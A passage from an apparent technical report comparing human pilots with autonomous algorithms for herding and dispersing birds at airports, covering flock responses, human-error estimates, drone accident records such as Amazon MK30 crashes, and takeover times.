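The trials tested only dispersal, so this result doesn't settle whether careful flying matters. White and colleagues counted a success when the whole flock left the habitat, and did not score whether it stayed together. With 60 flocks, they could also have missed a sizeable effect. Their estimate is compatible with either path having about three times the other's odds of clearing a field. A pilot who only wants the birds gone probably doesn't need to worry much about the shape of the path.

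On the first approach, at a steady 4 metres a second, the blackbirds took off when the drone was 40 metres away on average. That average covers only 62 of the 91 flocks, those for which the researchers could measure a take-off within 80 metres. Some of the others took off earlier, so the average distance for all flocks was probably greater. Larger flocks took off when the drone was farther away, by about 4 metres for every extra thousand birds, and flocks let the drone come about 2 metres closer with each hour that passed. BTO's *Behavioural responses of non-breeding waterbirds to drone approach* reports the same pattern with flock size in British waterbirds, perhaps because larger flocks have more birds keeping watch.

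The evidence on speed is mixed. In *Response of colonial Peruvian guano birds to flying UAVs*, neither horizontal speed nor descent speed changed how seabirds in colonies reacted, but height did. The birds reacted most often when the drone was 5 or 10 metres above them, and never when it was more than 50 metres above. In the speed tests they did no more than turn their heads, so these results may not apply to a chase. White and colleagues cite other work in which a faster drone got closer before mixed flocks took off. They also cite a study in which turkey vultures stayed away longer after slower flights, possibly because a slow drone spends more time in the area.

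A drone's shape and angle of approach had clearer effects on ducks and other waterfowl. According to *Evaluation of unmanned aerial vehicle shape, flight path and camera type*, most drone flights hardly disturbed them. A delta-winged drone disturbed them most, particularly when it flew straight at them instead of past them, or banked while losing height. Wild raptors hunting at similar heights disturbed the waterfowl far more, making most of the birds on the lake take off at once. The effect of a drone's size is harder to isolate, because drones of different sizes usually differ in shape and noise too.

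Species differ greatly in how close they let a drone come. *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds* reports that common terns took off when a drone was up to 173 metres away, and large gulls when it was up to 67 metres away. For black-headed gulls, the distance ranged from 5 to 126 metres, with a mean of 26 metres. In *Drones as a tool to study and monitor endangered Grey Crowned Cranes*, moving or flying away became the most likely response only when the drone was down to 9 metres, and flocks were more likely to leave than pairs or families.

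Most of these distances are for birds on the ground or on nests. Changing course in the air takes a bird less effort than taking off, so a flying bird may react at a different distance. An airport could use the figures to decide where to begin a cautious approach but should not build them into a limiter for herding.

### When aggression is a fault

In herding, time inside R_agg is a fault even if the flock stays intact. Herding requires the flock to turn moderately in a chosen direction, but hard pursuit produces a mix of sharp turns, dives and splits that neither a pilot nor an algorithm controls. For example, the egrets dived under the drone and carried on towards their destination, and the starlings burst apart when RobotFalcon attacked. The starling example comes from a much larger set of flights.

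Drones disperse flocks by chasing them, and a less aggressive flight is more likely to fail. At Workum, the ordinary drone provoked fewer escapes than RobotFalcon and left a fifth of its fields uncleared after five minutes. An algorithm like m-waypoint suits herding because it always stays outside R_agg, but this might make it a poor choice for clearing gulls off the grass.

Dispersed birds may turn towards the runway, so it would be sensible to allow hard pursuit only when no aircraft is due. It would also be sensible to score a dispersal flight by which way the birds go and how long they stay away. A close pass should count against the pilot or algorithm only if the task was herding, so someone has to record the task before the flight.

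### What the loons did to the model

The m-waypoint algorithm requires the right distance for each flock. The second round of live flights by Paranjape and colleagues, with loons, suggests that this distance would be hard to determine.

The drone started just off the loons' path and flew almost parallel to them. The loons were much faster, so each encounter was brief. Paranjape and colleagues traced the birds by hand from overhead video and found that what looked like one flock was several. They identified three that had clearly interacted with the drone, and all three bent away from it.

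They then fitted k_p, the strength of the birds' fear of the drone, to each flock. The model could not describe the third flock, which changed speed too drastically. For the other two, k_p was about 7,000 and 48,000, compared with 1,755 for the egrets.

These values feed directly into the minimum approach distance. Under the dense-flock formula, the distance grows with the square root of k_p, and under the sparse-flock formula with the cube root. With everything else held fixed, the distances relative to the egrets' are:

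| Flock | Fitted k_p | Dense-flock formula | Sparse-flock formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egrets | 1,755 | 1 | 1 |
| Loons, first flock | about 7,000 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Loons, second flock | about 48,000 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

If 10 metres were safe for the egrets, the second flock of loons would need 52 metres under one formula and 30 under the other. Correcting the arithmetic error in the egret estimate would increase these differences to nearly eightfold and fourfold. Even the two loon flocks, filmed in the same video, differ by a factor of 2.6 under the dense-flock formula.

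An error in either direction would spoil the engagement. In the model, the drone's push is k_p/d², where d is its distance from the flock. If the drone flew 10 metres from the second loon flock, as it did with the egrets, it would push the loons 27 times as hard as it pushed the egrets. Keeping the loons' distance of 52 metres from the egrets would reduce the push on them to a twenty-seventh of its strength at 10 metres, and they might well ignore it.

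Paranjape and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the spread. The parameters may depend strongly on the individual flock, more than on its species. The model's fear term may also be too simple, because it leaves out the drone's speed relative to the birds and its position relative to their line of flight. The drone was more or less straight ahead of the second loon flock, which gave the larger value.

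The size of the larger value suggests that the model is too simple. At 15 metres, the distance used for the egrets, a k_p of 48,000 implies an acceleration of 213 metres per second squared, more than twenty times gravity, which a loon could not plausibly manage. The egrets' value implies about 0.8 times gravity at the same distance, which is an ordinary steep turn. The larger value therefore probably reflects something besides fear, such as the angle of the encounter, and the flocks might appear more alike in a model that included the angle.

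The fivefold range therefore illustrates how sensitive the formulas are, but it doesn't measure how much safe distances vary. It is also based on the assumption that all three flocks had equally strong bonds between their members. Paranjape and colleagues estimated k_s, the gain for those bonds, for the two loon flocks when they assumed that a bird may respond to a neighbour that does not respond to it. But they don't report the values, and they call identifying k_s an open problem. If more fearful birds also have stronger bonds, the safe distance would vary less.

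The loons' k_g, the tendency to return to a preferred heading, came out at roughly zero, and they didn't go back to their old course after passing the drone. This makes herding easier in one way, because a single push has a lasting effect. But the algorithm picks its target on the assumption that the flock will resume a known heading, so it could not predict where loons like these would go next.

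### Why one flock turns and another splits

Research on starlings explains some of this variety. In *A mechanistic understanding of collective escape in starling flocks*, Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues (2026) examined videos of 19 flocks that RobotFalcon had pursued. In ten of the flocks, different parts did different things at the same time. One part might turn back while another dived, with a thin line of birds joining the two.

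The team then built a simulation of 20 to 5,000 birds in which each bird responds to its seven nearest neighbours. Birds become more alert as the predator approaches and may then turn or dive, and their neighbours copy them. Flocks split when a turn spread too slowly to reach every bird, or when two birds reacted early and turned in opposite directions. These opposing turns happened particularly when the predator came from behind the middle of the flock, which gave the two halves different escape routes.

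This suggests herding a flock from one side, where the nearest birds all have the same way out. The "drive" command in the virtual-reality experiment put the robot directly behind the flock's centre. That worked on simulated animals on flat ground, but it might divide a flock of starlings if the drone came close enough to alarm them. The m-waypoint algorithm would probably choose a side more often, because it favours positions that turn the flock.

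Papadopoulou and colleagues also found that a simulated flock's response depends on what has just happened to it. Birds that bunched up during a turn later spread out until they were farther apart than before the attack, although they were following the same rules. The same flock can therefore respond differently to a second approach. An algorithm that uses only the birds' current positions and fixed settings would miss this, as would a pilot who arrived halfway through.

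The researchers point out that different rules can produce the same patterns in a simulation, so the model may reproduce the flock's behaviour without correctly describing the rules each bird follows. The model also covers only one species. On current evidence, researchers can predict roughly how often starlings under pursuit will turn, tighten or split, and which approaches make a split more likely. They cannot predict what a particular flock will do next, since that can depend on which bird reacts first.

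### Autonomous drones and real birds

The clearest test of an autonomous system on live birds took place on a roof in Switzerland. *Autonomous Detection and Deterrence of Pigeons on Buildings by Drones* (Schiano, Natter and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that used a rooftop camera and a neural network to find pigeons, then sent a small quadrotor to hover at their position until they left. According to The Droning Company, the drone did not search for the birds itself because roofs are large, pigeons are small, and searching would drain the battery.

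The team first recorded the pigeons for 21 days without the drone, then ran the system for five days, during which the drone flew 55 times, or 11 times a day. The number of pigeons and the length of their stays fell significantly. Because the two periods did not overlap, a change in the weather or in the pigeons' food supply could explain part of the drop. (*Geofenced Unmanned Aerial Robotic Defender for Deer Detection and Deterrence (GUARD)* (2025) wrongly spreads the 55 flights over 21 days.)

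New Atlas reports that safety rules required someone to authorise every take-off, and a supervisor stood by to take control if the system failed. This was supervised autonomy, although Schiano and colleagues describe the system as a fully autonomous alternative to existing methods.

Large flocks of pigeons often left as soon as the drone took off 40 to 60 metres away, while small groups often let it come within a few metres, according to Professional Pest Manager's *LATEST IN BIRD-SCARING DRONE TECHNOLOGY*. The system could cope with both because it only had to fly to a point and hover. It did not need to estimate R_agg or keep a flock together, and a split hardly mattered as long as both parts left the roof. But this routine did not include a response to a bird that attacks the drone, so the supervisor would have had to deal with that.

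In vineyard tests, Wang, Griffin and colleagues flew a six-rotor drone broadcasting distress calls towards flocks of ravens, cockatoos and starlings. In nine successful trials, every bird fled, on average when the drone was about 100 metres away. The cockatoos and starlings left the vineyard, although one starling flock came back after five minutes and perched on power lines before flying off again. The ravens moved only about 450 metres and stayed in the vineyard. At an airport, a flock that moved that far could end up on another runway.

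Silvereyes, which are much smaller, behaved so differently that Wang and colleagues had to compare their activity before and after the flights instead. Activity fell, but White and colleagues note that the silvereyes had taken cover in the vines and had not necessarily left. A system that uses a camera to count moving birds would likewise mistake hidden birds for birds that had left.

DPIRD's *Deterring birds from vineyards* reports that, in a follow-up comparison, the drone deterred large birds better than reflective scaring objects did but was less effective with small ones. The researchers thought that more frequent flights, and calls closer to those of the target species, might help. The drone could fly GPS-planned routes, but the researchers listed autonomous technology as future work, so the trials are better evidence about birds than about machine control.

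Washington State University's *Automated drones could scare birds off agricultural fields* (2022) describes a more ambitious system, in which drones launch automatically, with nobody nearby, when cameras spot blackbirds feeding on grapes. However, the university's photograph from its vineyard tests shows a manually operated drone. According to DroneXL (2020), the FAA then allowed automated flights only if an operator kept the drone in sight and could take over.

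The company Aerium Analytics recently reported that Robird displaced 94 percent of birds in its Australian orchard trials and cut fruit loss by 89 percent in the blocks it monitored. Pilots flew Robird by hand in the company's earlier work, so these results are not evidence for autonomous control unless Aerium shows that a machine steered it in the trials.

These trials show that a machine can find birds, fly to them and frighten them off, at least for a few days. That is probably enough for some dispersal work at airports, but none of the trials tested herding. When the birds did something unexpected, such as settling elsewhere or hiding, a person had to notice it and decide what it meant.

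### Getting used to the drone

Birds learn to ignore most things that never hurt them. Aberystwyth University calls this the key issue with any bird-scaring device and notes that even lasers need to move randomly to stop birds adapting. A five-day drone trial with pigeons on a Swiss roof was too short to rule this out, and Wevolver notes that the birds might eventually learn that the drone is harmless.

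RobotFalcon's effect did not fade over three months, though its targets may have been new birds each day. Aerium says its orchard flights became more effective over time, with "no signs of habituation", but it sells the system. Catherine Lindell, an ornithologist at Michigan State University, told DroneXL that making drones as much like predators as possible would probably reduce habituation. Her own 2018 tests in a cherry orchard were inconclusive, as bird numbers were only sometimes lower when drones were flying.

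Repetition is a risk with both kinds of control, because an algorithm with fixed settings or a tired pilot may fly much the same approach every morning. The m-waypoint algorithm samples its positions at random, which might slow habituation a little, although Paranjape and colleagues introduced the sampling for other reasons. Aberystwyth University describes a proposed method, Anti-adaptive Harmful Birds Repelling, in which software learns by trial and error as the birds adapt.

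It is hard to learn from results how well a manoeuvre works, because birds also leave for reasons unrelated to the drone. In the North Dakota fields, the chance that a flock would abandon the area was about 12 percent early in the morning and rose through the day. White and colleagues think the later departures had more to do with birds being full and flying to their night-time roosts than with the drone. A learning algorithm that tried a new manoeuvre in the afternoon would therefore overestimate its effect. A pilot could easily make the same mistake, but one who knew the birds' daily routine would have a reason to doubt the result.

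An airport could detect habituation by measuring a resident flock's reaction distance on every visit, at the same time of day and with the same kind of approach. A steady fall would show, before engagements began to fail, that the birds were losing their fear. An algorithm could log the distance automatically. Pilots would need the same tracking equipment, since few people would notice it shrinking by a metre a week.

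### Meeting an unfamiliar flock

Supporters of human pilots often say that people adapt better to unfamiliar birds, which is a reasonable guess that the piloted trials don't test. An algorithm can also adapt if its designers let it. For instance, a drone could begin far out, push gently and measure the response. Under the Caltech model, a flock with the egrets' k_p would accelerate away from a drone 60 metres off at about 0.5 metres per second squared, if it reacted at all, while a flock like the second group of loons would accelerate at about 13. Even poor tracking could distinguish the two, and the drone could set its distance accordingly before coming closer.

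A fair test would use a species that the pilot had never worked with and that had not been used to set up the algorithm. The pilot and the algorithm would fly the same drone with the same information about the birds, at similar times of day and with flocks of similar size. The test would measure how long the drone spends inside R_agg before it backs off, how many approaches it needs before the flock turns the right way, and whether the second approach is better than the first.

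The adaptive algorithm should also be compared with the same algorithm on fixed settings, and the free pilot with a pilot following a rule such as "stay 30 metres away". If the adaptive algorithm does no better than the fixed one, its measurements of the flock are not helping. If the free pilot does no better than the one following the rule, the free pilot's judgement has added nothing on these flocks, however skilled the flying looks.

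The test should include flocks that split, because pilots and algorithms are most likely to differ in how they handle them. The right part to follow is usually the one heading for the protected zone, even if it is smaller. An algorithm that steers by the centre of the whole flock could target a point between the two parts, where there are no birds. A pilot who had both parts in view would probably see the problem at once, but might chase the larger part out of habit.

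## How pilots and algorithms perform under stress

When a flock splits without warning, the pilot or algorithm steering the drone may have only seconds to respond. They fail under different kinds of strain, so stress needs a separate definition for each. For a pilot, it means too little time, too much to watch, fatigue, or fear of the consequences of a mistake. A pilot near the end of a night shift could face all four if gulls rose off the grass with an airliner two minutes away. For an algorithm, stress means anything that makes its data wrong or its rules unsuitable, such as a faulty sensor, strong wind, a lost radio link or a situation outside its design or training.

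Pilots under stress often get worse gradually, and a colleague may notice jerky steering or slow replies on the radio. But a program that receives a false altitude can fly smoothly until it crashes.

### A formula for human error

The nuclear industry has long used human reliability analysis to estimate how often control-room staff make mistakes. One of the simpler methods is SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission documented in 2005. An analyst starts with a base error probability and multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes the job harder or easier.

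The web guide *SPAR-H* gives two base probabilities of human error: 1 in 100 for diagnosis, which means working out what is happening and what to do about it, and 1 in 1,000 for carrying out a known procedure. The method adjusts these probabilities for eight factors: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, written procedures, equipment design, fitness for duty and the way the organisation runs its work.

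Suppose an experienced pilot is chasing gulls when the flock splits and one part turns towards the approach path. The pilot has to decide whether to follow that part or break off. This is a diagnosis, so the base probability is 0.01. SPAR-H multiplies it by 10 if there is barely enough time, by 2 for high stress and by 0.5 for a highly experienced person:

P = 0.01 × 10 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.10

The pilot would get about one such decision in ten wrong. Poor fitness, which includes fatigue, multiplies the probability by 5, and low experience multiplies it by 10. With several adverse factors, simple multiplication can give a probability above 1, so SPAR-H uses a corrected formula when there are three or more. If F is the product of all the multipliers, then for a diagnosis

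P = 0.01F / (0.01(F − 1) + 1)

| Pilot under high stress | F | Chance of a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced, with normal time | 1 | 1% |
| Experienced, with barely enough time | 10 | 10% |
| Experienced but tired, with barely enough time | 50 | 34% |
| Novice, with barely enough time | 200 | 67% |

In this example, lack of time does more harm than stress. An airport that accepted these figures might gain more from detecting flocks earlier than from finding calmer pilots. Analysts following the NRC's step-by-step guidance also account for dependence, where one error makes the next more likely. For example, a pilot who misjudges which part of the flock is dangerous may well also misjudge when to break off.

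The percentages look much more precise than they are. Boring and Blackman, of Idaho National Laboratory, noted that the main SPAR-H documents did not explain where the multipliers came from. They traced most of the multipliers to an older handbook for nuclear plants, which relied heavily on expert judgment. Researchers adapting the method for the petroleum industry proposed changing its factors and multipliers, and it would presumably need changes for drone pilots too. Stress and complexity also tend to rise together, so multiplying by both can count the same difficulty twice.

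SPAR-H can still help an airport decide which working conditions to improve first. But comparing its 10 percent estimate with an algorithm's measured failure rate would be a mistake, because nobody has checked that estimate against real flights.

*SafeSpect* (2025) cites an eye-tracking study by Borowik and colleagues in which both beginners and advanced pilots concentrated so heavily on the camera feed that they nearly hit things. A pilot herding birds several kilometres away would depend on that feed. This is a reason to have a second person watch for aircraft, as the Robird crews did, and to give the pilot less to do. Participants in the virtual-reality experiment reported a lower workload when the robot positioned itself.

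### What accident studies count as human error

Accident records are of limited use for comparing people with machines because studies of them disagree widely. *Qualitative and Quantitative Risk Analysis and Safety Assessment of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2019) collects earlier studies that attribute 11, 15, 17, 48 and 65 percent of accidents to pilot error. The studies cover different drones and periods, and some of their categories are hard to compare. The study with the 48 percent figure, for instance, lists mid-air collisions as a separate "error" with 19 percent, although a collision is an outcome that either a pilot or a machine can cause.

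*Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters* (Wild, Murray and Baxter, 2016), the best-known civil study, reviewed 152 events from around the world between 2006 and 2015. Technical problems caused 64 percent of them, according to *Tech issues cause most drone accidents, study finds* (2016). Wild and others later found that human factors were becoming more important.

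In *A human factors accident analysis framework for UAV loss of control*, El Safany and Bromfield (2025) analysed 60 British accidents in which a drone left its intended path. They treated the first event in each sequence as the cause and later events as contributing factors. Design and manufacturing errors came first in 22 cases, or 34 percent of the 64 reports they started with.

Classifying each accident by its first cause affects the result. If a propeller comes loose and the pilot then freezes, the accident counts as a manufacturing error, even if a better pilot could have landed safely. In 35 events, nobody attempted a recovery. Some of those drones may have been impossible to recover, but the figure suggests that pilots influence the outcome more than the list of first causes implies.

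Most of the pilots were also inexperienced. Half had no more than 10.5 hours on the type of drone they were flying, and 62 percent of the accidents involved pilots with fewer than 20 hours on that type. This may be because practice prevents accidents, or only because newcomers make most of the flights.

Military figures vary just as much. An FAA review of US Army, Navy and Air Force drones found human factors in 21 to 68 percent of accidents, depending on the aircraft. The author categorized the accidents using the causes given in the reports, the opinion of safety staff and personal judgment. One accident could fall into several categories. In *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*, the US Army attributes most of its drone mishaps to equipment but says that those involving human error rose significantly between fiscal years 2019 and 2021.

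Labelling an accident as human or machine error can be arbitrary, as one in Oregon shows. In February 2025 Amazon was testing how its MK30 delivery drone would handle an emergency landing. Staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30, which detected the other drone, descended and hit the cart. The MK30 came to rest, took off again unexpectedly, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) gives the probable cause as the aircraft's failure to stay clear of an obstacle, but it also lists "Aircraft control - Pilot" among its findings, under personnel issues. The accident would therefore be classified as human error by a researcher counting findings and as machine error by one counting probable causes.

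These studies also leave out failed engagements, so a pilot who scattered every flock but never hit anything would not appear in them. To compare the crash risk of pilots and algorithms, a researcher would need to know how many hours each had flown.

### Rule-breaking near Los Angeles

Some human failures have little to do with stress. On 9 January 2025, Peter Akemann launched a drone from the top of a parking structure in Santa Monica to look at damage from the Palisades fire. He flew it at least 2,500 metres and lost sight of it. The drone then hit a Super Scooper, a firefighting aircraft from Quebec with two people on board, and made a hole about 3 by 6 inches in the left wing.

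The FAA had temporarily banned drones from the area. According to the Justice Department's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), the aircraft needed at least $65,169 in repairs and could not fight the fire until they were finished. NBC Los Angeles reported that authorities found no evidence that Akemann meant to hit the aircraft.

Akemann was sightseeing and had no deadline. He broke the rules and flew a drone he could not see, and SPAR-H's multipliers for stress and time would not explain either action. It would be unfair to treat the collision as evidence against the reliability of a trained airport crew with an observer and a radio.

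The loss of visual contact is more relevant to airports. In the worked example for egrets, herding had to start about 3.5 kilometres out, farther than Akemann flew. A careful, authorised pilot would also lose sight of a small drone at that distance and, like an algorithm, would need another way to detect aircraft. A software boundary that included the temporary flight ban could have kept Akemann's drone away from the fire, whether a pilot or an algorithm was steering.

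### Amazon's false landings

Some of the best evidence of how autonomous drones fail comes from federal investigations into several crashes of Amazon's MK30, a delivery drone that takes off, flies and lands autonomously. At about 83 pounds, the MK30 is much larger than a bird drone, but it relies on the same kinds of sensors and software.

On 16 December 2024, an Amazon MK30 drone was returning to its landing pad at the company's test range in Oregon when it shut down its propellers 66 metres above the ground. Four minutes later a second drone did the same at 56 metres, and both were destroyed. In each case, faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, led the software to treat the drone as landed.

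Accounts differ on the weather. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), Claims Journal's reprint of a Bloomberg article, says that the drones were flying in light rain. According to NTSB documents it cites, a software update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The probable cause reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* mentions a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update but not rain. The update is well established as a cause, but rain's role remains in doubt. If there was no rain, the case is more troubling for automation, because the software failed without bad weather.

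The previous model, the MK27, had two switches underneath that closed when the drone touched the ground. According to a person familiar with the design, its software required two of its three sensors to agree before registering a landing. A false lidar reading would not have been enough while both switches were open. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30 but disputes that they would have prevented the crashes. It told Bloomberg that it had found other ways to replicate what the switches did, and that it now uses several sensor inputs so that one bad lidar reading cannot cause an accident.

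A pilot landing the drone by eye would have been very unlikely to shut down the motors at 66 metres. Supporters of human control are thinking of mistakes like this, which would be obvious to almost anyone watching. An airport's bird drone could fail similarly if, for example, its software mistook a patch of fog for the ground.

Software errors of this kind also occur outside Amazon. In March 2025 a Pelican, an aircraft made by Pyka, unexpectedly switched to the mode for abandoning a take-off, cut its throttle too early and landed hard. RecallCheck's *PYKA INC PELICAN* reproduces the finding on probable cause, which was a software error in the autonomous flight control system.

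### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The weather was clear and calm, with visibility of ten miles. According to the federal record reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), events that morning ran as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstructions |
| 7:30–8:00 | A construction crew raises the crane |
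| 9:49 | The first drone hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

Amazon normally made a second scan at about midday, so a new obstacle could go unnoticed for five hours. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane reached about 197 feet. NTSB Reports shows the second drone dropping from 200 feet to 60 feet in its last four seconds of data, but FLYING notes that it is unclear whether the drop came before or after the impact.

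The factual reports do not assign a cause. DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) suggests that either the autonomous systems or the flight planning failed. Both probably contributed. The drones did not avoid a large object in good light, and the route planners relied on a survey that was out of date before the first drone left. Amazon responded by having people do more visual inspections.

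A pilot with a forward camera would probably have seen the crane, although the eye-tracking results give some reason for doubt. An airport could face the same problem with a maintenance crane beside a hangar or a new mast on neighbouring land. Its staff would need to update the drone's map whenever something went up, rather than at fixed times of day.

In both Oregon and Arizona, a second drone repeated the first one's failure within minutes. These are common-cause failures, in which one flaw or condition makes several drones fail in the same way. Two pilots can also share a blind spot, for example if both receive the same wrong briefing, but the second pilot might still notice the crane.

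Autonomous drones have also hit thin cables. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable while climbing away from a delivery in Waco, Texas. On 20 November 2026, another hit a fibre-optic cable near Detroit, struck a garage and became entangled in power lines, according to *Amazon’s Seven-Minute Shampoo Drone Delivery Ends in a Federal Investigation* (Gil, 2026). Amazon says its drones now make nearly 6,000 flights a day, so crashes like these are rare per flight, and they are more useful for studying how autonomous drones fail than for estimating how often they do.

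### Wind and lost links

A steady wind affects some tasks much more than others. It barely changes the distance between the drone and the flock, because it carries both along together, but it can push the drone towards a runway, which stays still. For a falcon-shaped drone, a wind of 10 metres a second towards the runway would lengthen the turn at the boundary from about 50 metres to about 90. A monitor that ignored the wind would start the turn too late, and so might a pilot used to calm days. Gusts are harder for both the monitor and the pilot, because they push the drone about unpredictably while the birds make their own corrections.

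Loss of communication was the most frequent cause of the 152 events that Wild and colleagues reviewed, according to General Aviation News' *Most drone accidents cause by technology failures* (2016). Alan Hobbs, a human factors researcher at San Jose State University and NASA, told Marchbank that no radio link works perfectly all the time, so remote pilots have to prepare for losing it.

Drones usually have a fixed routine for emergencies, such as hovering, landing or flying home. Any of these can be unsafe at an airport, because the drone may hover in an approach path, block a runway by landing on it, or cross a runway while flying straight home. The airport therefore has to choose the routine for each area in advance and tell the tower what the drone will do.

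Even an algorithm on board the drone depends on a link to the ground if a radar there supplies the flock's positions. Egrets can close from R_fear to R_agg, the sharp-evasion distance, in about a second, so after two seconds without new data the drone could be well inside R_agg even if the last known positions showed the birds farther away. The safest rule would be for the drone to back away after about a second without new data, unless its own sensors can detect the birds.

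A link that partly works can be more dangerous than one that fails completely, as in the Global Hawk crash, where the pilot left a frozen control station connected.

### What drone racing shows

Drone racing pits pilots directly against algorithms under extreme time pressure. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes races between an autonomous drone called Swift and three champion pilots on a course with seven gates. Swift flew using its own camera and computer and won 15 of 25 races. In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology with a single forward-facing camera beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League in Abu Dhabi.

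Swift took about 40 milliseconds to turn what it sensed into a command, compared with about 220 milliseconds for expert pilots. An approaching egret would cover 0.4 metres in the shorter time and 2 metres in the longer. This supports the argument that a machine can work with a smaller safety margin than a person, provided it has the birds' locations.

That condition was much easier to meet in a race, because the gates stood still and Swift had trained in simulation for that particular course. Birds at an airport move, including in response to the drone. A racing drone can also take risks that an airport could not accept, because a crash usually means only a lost race.

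Swift lost ten races, four after colliding with the opponent's drone, two after hitting a gate and four because it was slower. The collisions with opponents suggest a risk for bird control, where the drone has to fly close to moving animals without touching them.

Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that human pilots can crash at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, which Swift had not been trained to do. People also coped better with changes in lighting, since Swift's vision system relied on the surroundings looking as they had in training. More training could address both weaknesses, but an airport would first have to know which changes to train for. The races show that a machine can outfly the best pilots on a known course, but they provide much less evidence about how it would handle an unfamiliar flock at dusk.

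### Can a person take over?

A person who watches an automated drone may be poorly prepared to take over when something goes wrong, although supporters of automation often cite this backup as a safeguard. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave people the parts that the designers could not automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator also does the job less often, and so may be out of practice when an emergency calls for unusual skill.

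People are poorly suited to monitoring. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Alan Hobbs made a similar point to Marchbank about drones, adding that an operator who goes suddenly from monotony to an emergency may be startled. He suggested that control rooms with comfortable chairs and subdued lighting might make this worse.

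In 2026 the NTSB found that overreliance on automation had contributed to two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, and called for better ways to detect distracted drivers. Bird control is a different job, but there too a system that usually works gives people little reason to keep watching it.

Bird control might suffer less from this during flights. A Robird flight lasted five or six minutes, which is short enough for most people to stay alert. The wait between flights is the greater danger, because a supervisor who has spent three hours beside a silent radar display may be slow to understand what is happening when the alarm sounds.

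Some evidence suggests that drone pilots intervene successfully. For *Avoiding automation surprise*, Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones, five from the Royal Air Force and four from commercial organisations. Each described one intervention that the pilot had initiated and one that the system had prompted.

In three of the nine cases where the pilot stepped in first, the aircraft had a fault that its system had not yet reported. In three others the pilot was avoiding bad weather, in two correcting an earlier input error, and in one avoiding other aircraft. When the system raised the alarm, the pilots often had to work out what had failed before they could choose a response. Four of those nine cases involved air data sensors, which measure quantities such as airspeed.

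The interviews show that an attentive person can catch faults that the automation misses, but they don't show how often people fail to catch them, because Grindley and colleagues asked only about events that ended without a crash. The pilots also worked in crews and averaged 527 hours on such aircraft, far more than the pilots in the British accident reports.

### How many seconds there are

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found a mean of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers can take much longer when they have no urgent reason to resume control. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control when they felt ready, and they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

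A drone pilot might be faster or slower than a driver. The pilot may already be holding the controls, but has to work out which way a distant drone is facing and cannot feel it move. The car figures are a rough guide to set against the time available in some situations at an airport:

| Situation | Time available |
|---|---|
| Egrets at 9 m/s approach a hovering drone, from 20 m to 10 m | 1.1 seconds |
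| A drone at 4 m/s approaches a stationary flock, from 20 m to 10 m | 2.5 seconds |
| A drone falls from 66 m after its motors stop | under 4 seconds |
| A drone at 10 m/s crosses a 50 m margin beside a runway | 5 seconds |
| An airliner at 70 m/s approaches a drone 1 km away | 14 seconds |
| A drone and a helicopter 2 km apart close at 72 m/s | 28 seconds |

A person who took over in the average time would be too late to protect the spacing in either of the first two cases. SPAR-H counts both as certain failures because it sets the error probability to 1 when there is not enough time to act. Someone watching the Oregon drones would have had about a second left after taking over, with the motors off and the drone falling fast.

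Beside the runway, a pilot who took over in 2.7 seconds would have 2.3 seconds left to stop the drone. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, a drone flying at 10 metres a second needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop, so a quick pilot would just manage it but a distracted one would not. An automatic monitor of the kind used in run-time assurance is a much better safeguard here because it can act within a fraction of a second.

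Human supervision is more realistic with the airliner. If the drone can accelerate sideways at 5 metres per second squared, it can move 40 metres in four seconds. An average takeover brings the total to about seven seconds, half the time available. Someone as slow as the slowest driver in Eriksson and Stanton's study would still be reacting when the airliner arrived. The airport should therefore have the drone leave the approach path well before an aircraft is due, and keep human takeover as a backup.

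People are more useful when they can act early. A supervisor who hears the tower clear an aircraft to land has perhaps a minute or two to call the drone back, and a wildlife officer who sees geese settling on the wrong side of the runway may have longer. The supervisor can make these decisions about the engagement without taking the controls.

Even then, someone has to notice the problem. In Arizona, more than seven minutes passed between the first collision and the second drone's departure, which was ample time to stop the flight. If Amazon's software had grounded every drone on that route as soon as one stopped reporting, preventing the second collision would not have depended on a person noticing the first.

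## What aviation rules require of whoever controls the drone

Aviation law limits who may control a drone, so an airport cannot choose between a pilot and an algorithm on performance alone. US rules require almost every commercial drone flight to have a person who can direct the drone, even when that person would react too slowly to help. A proposed rule would remove the requirement for a certified pilot on flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), but it might not cover bird control on an airfield.

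### The certified pilot under Part 107

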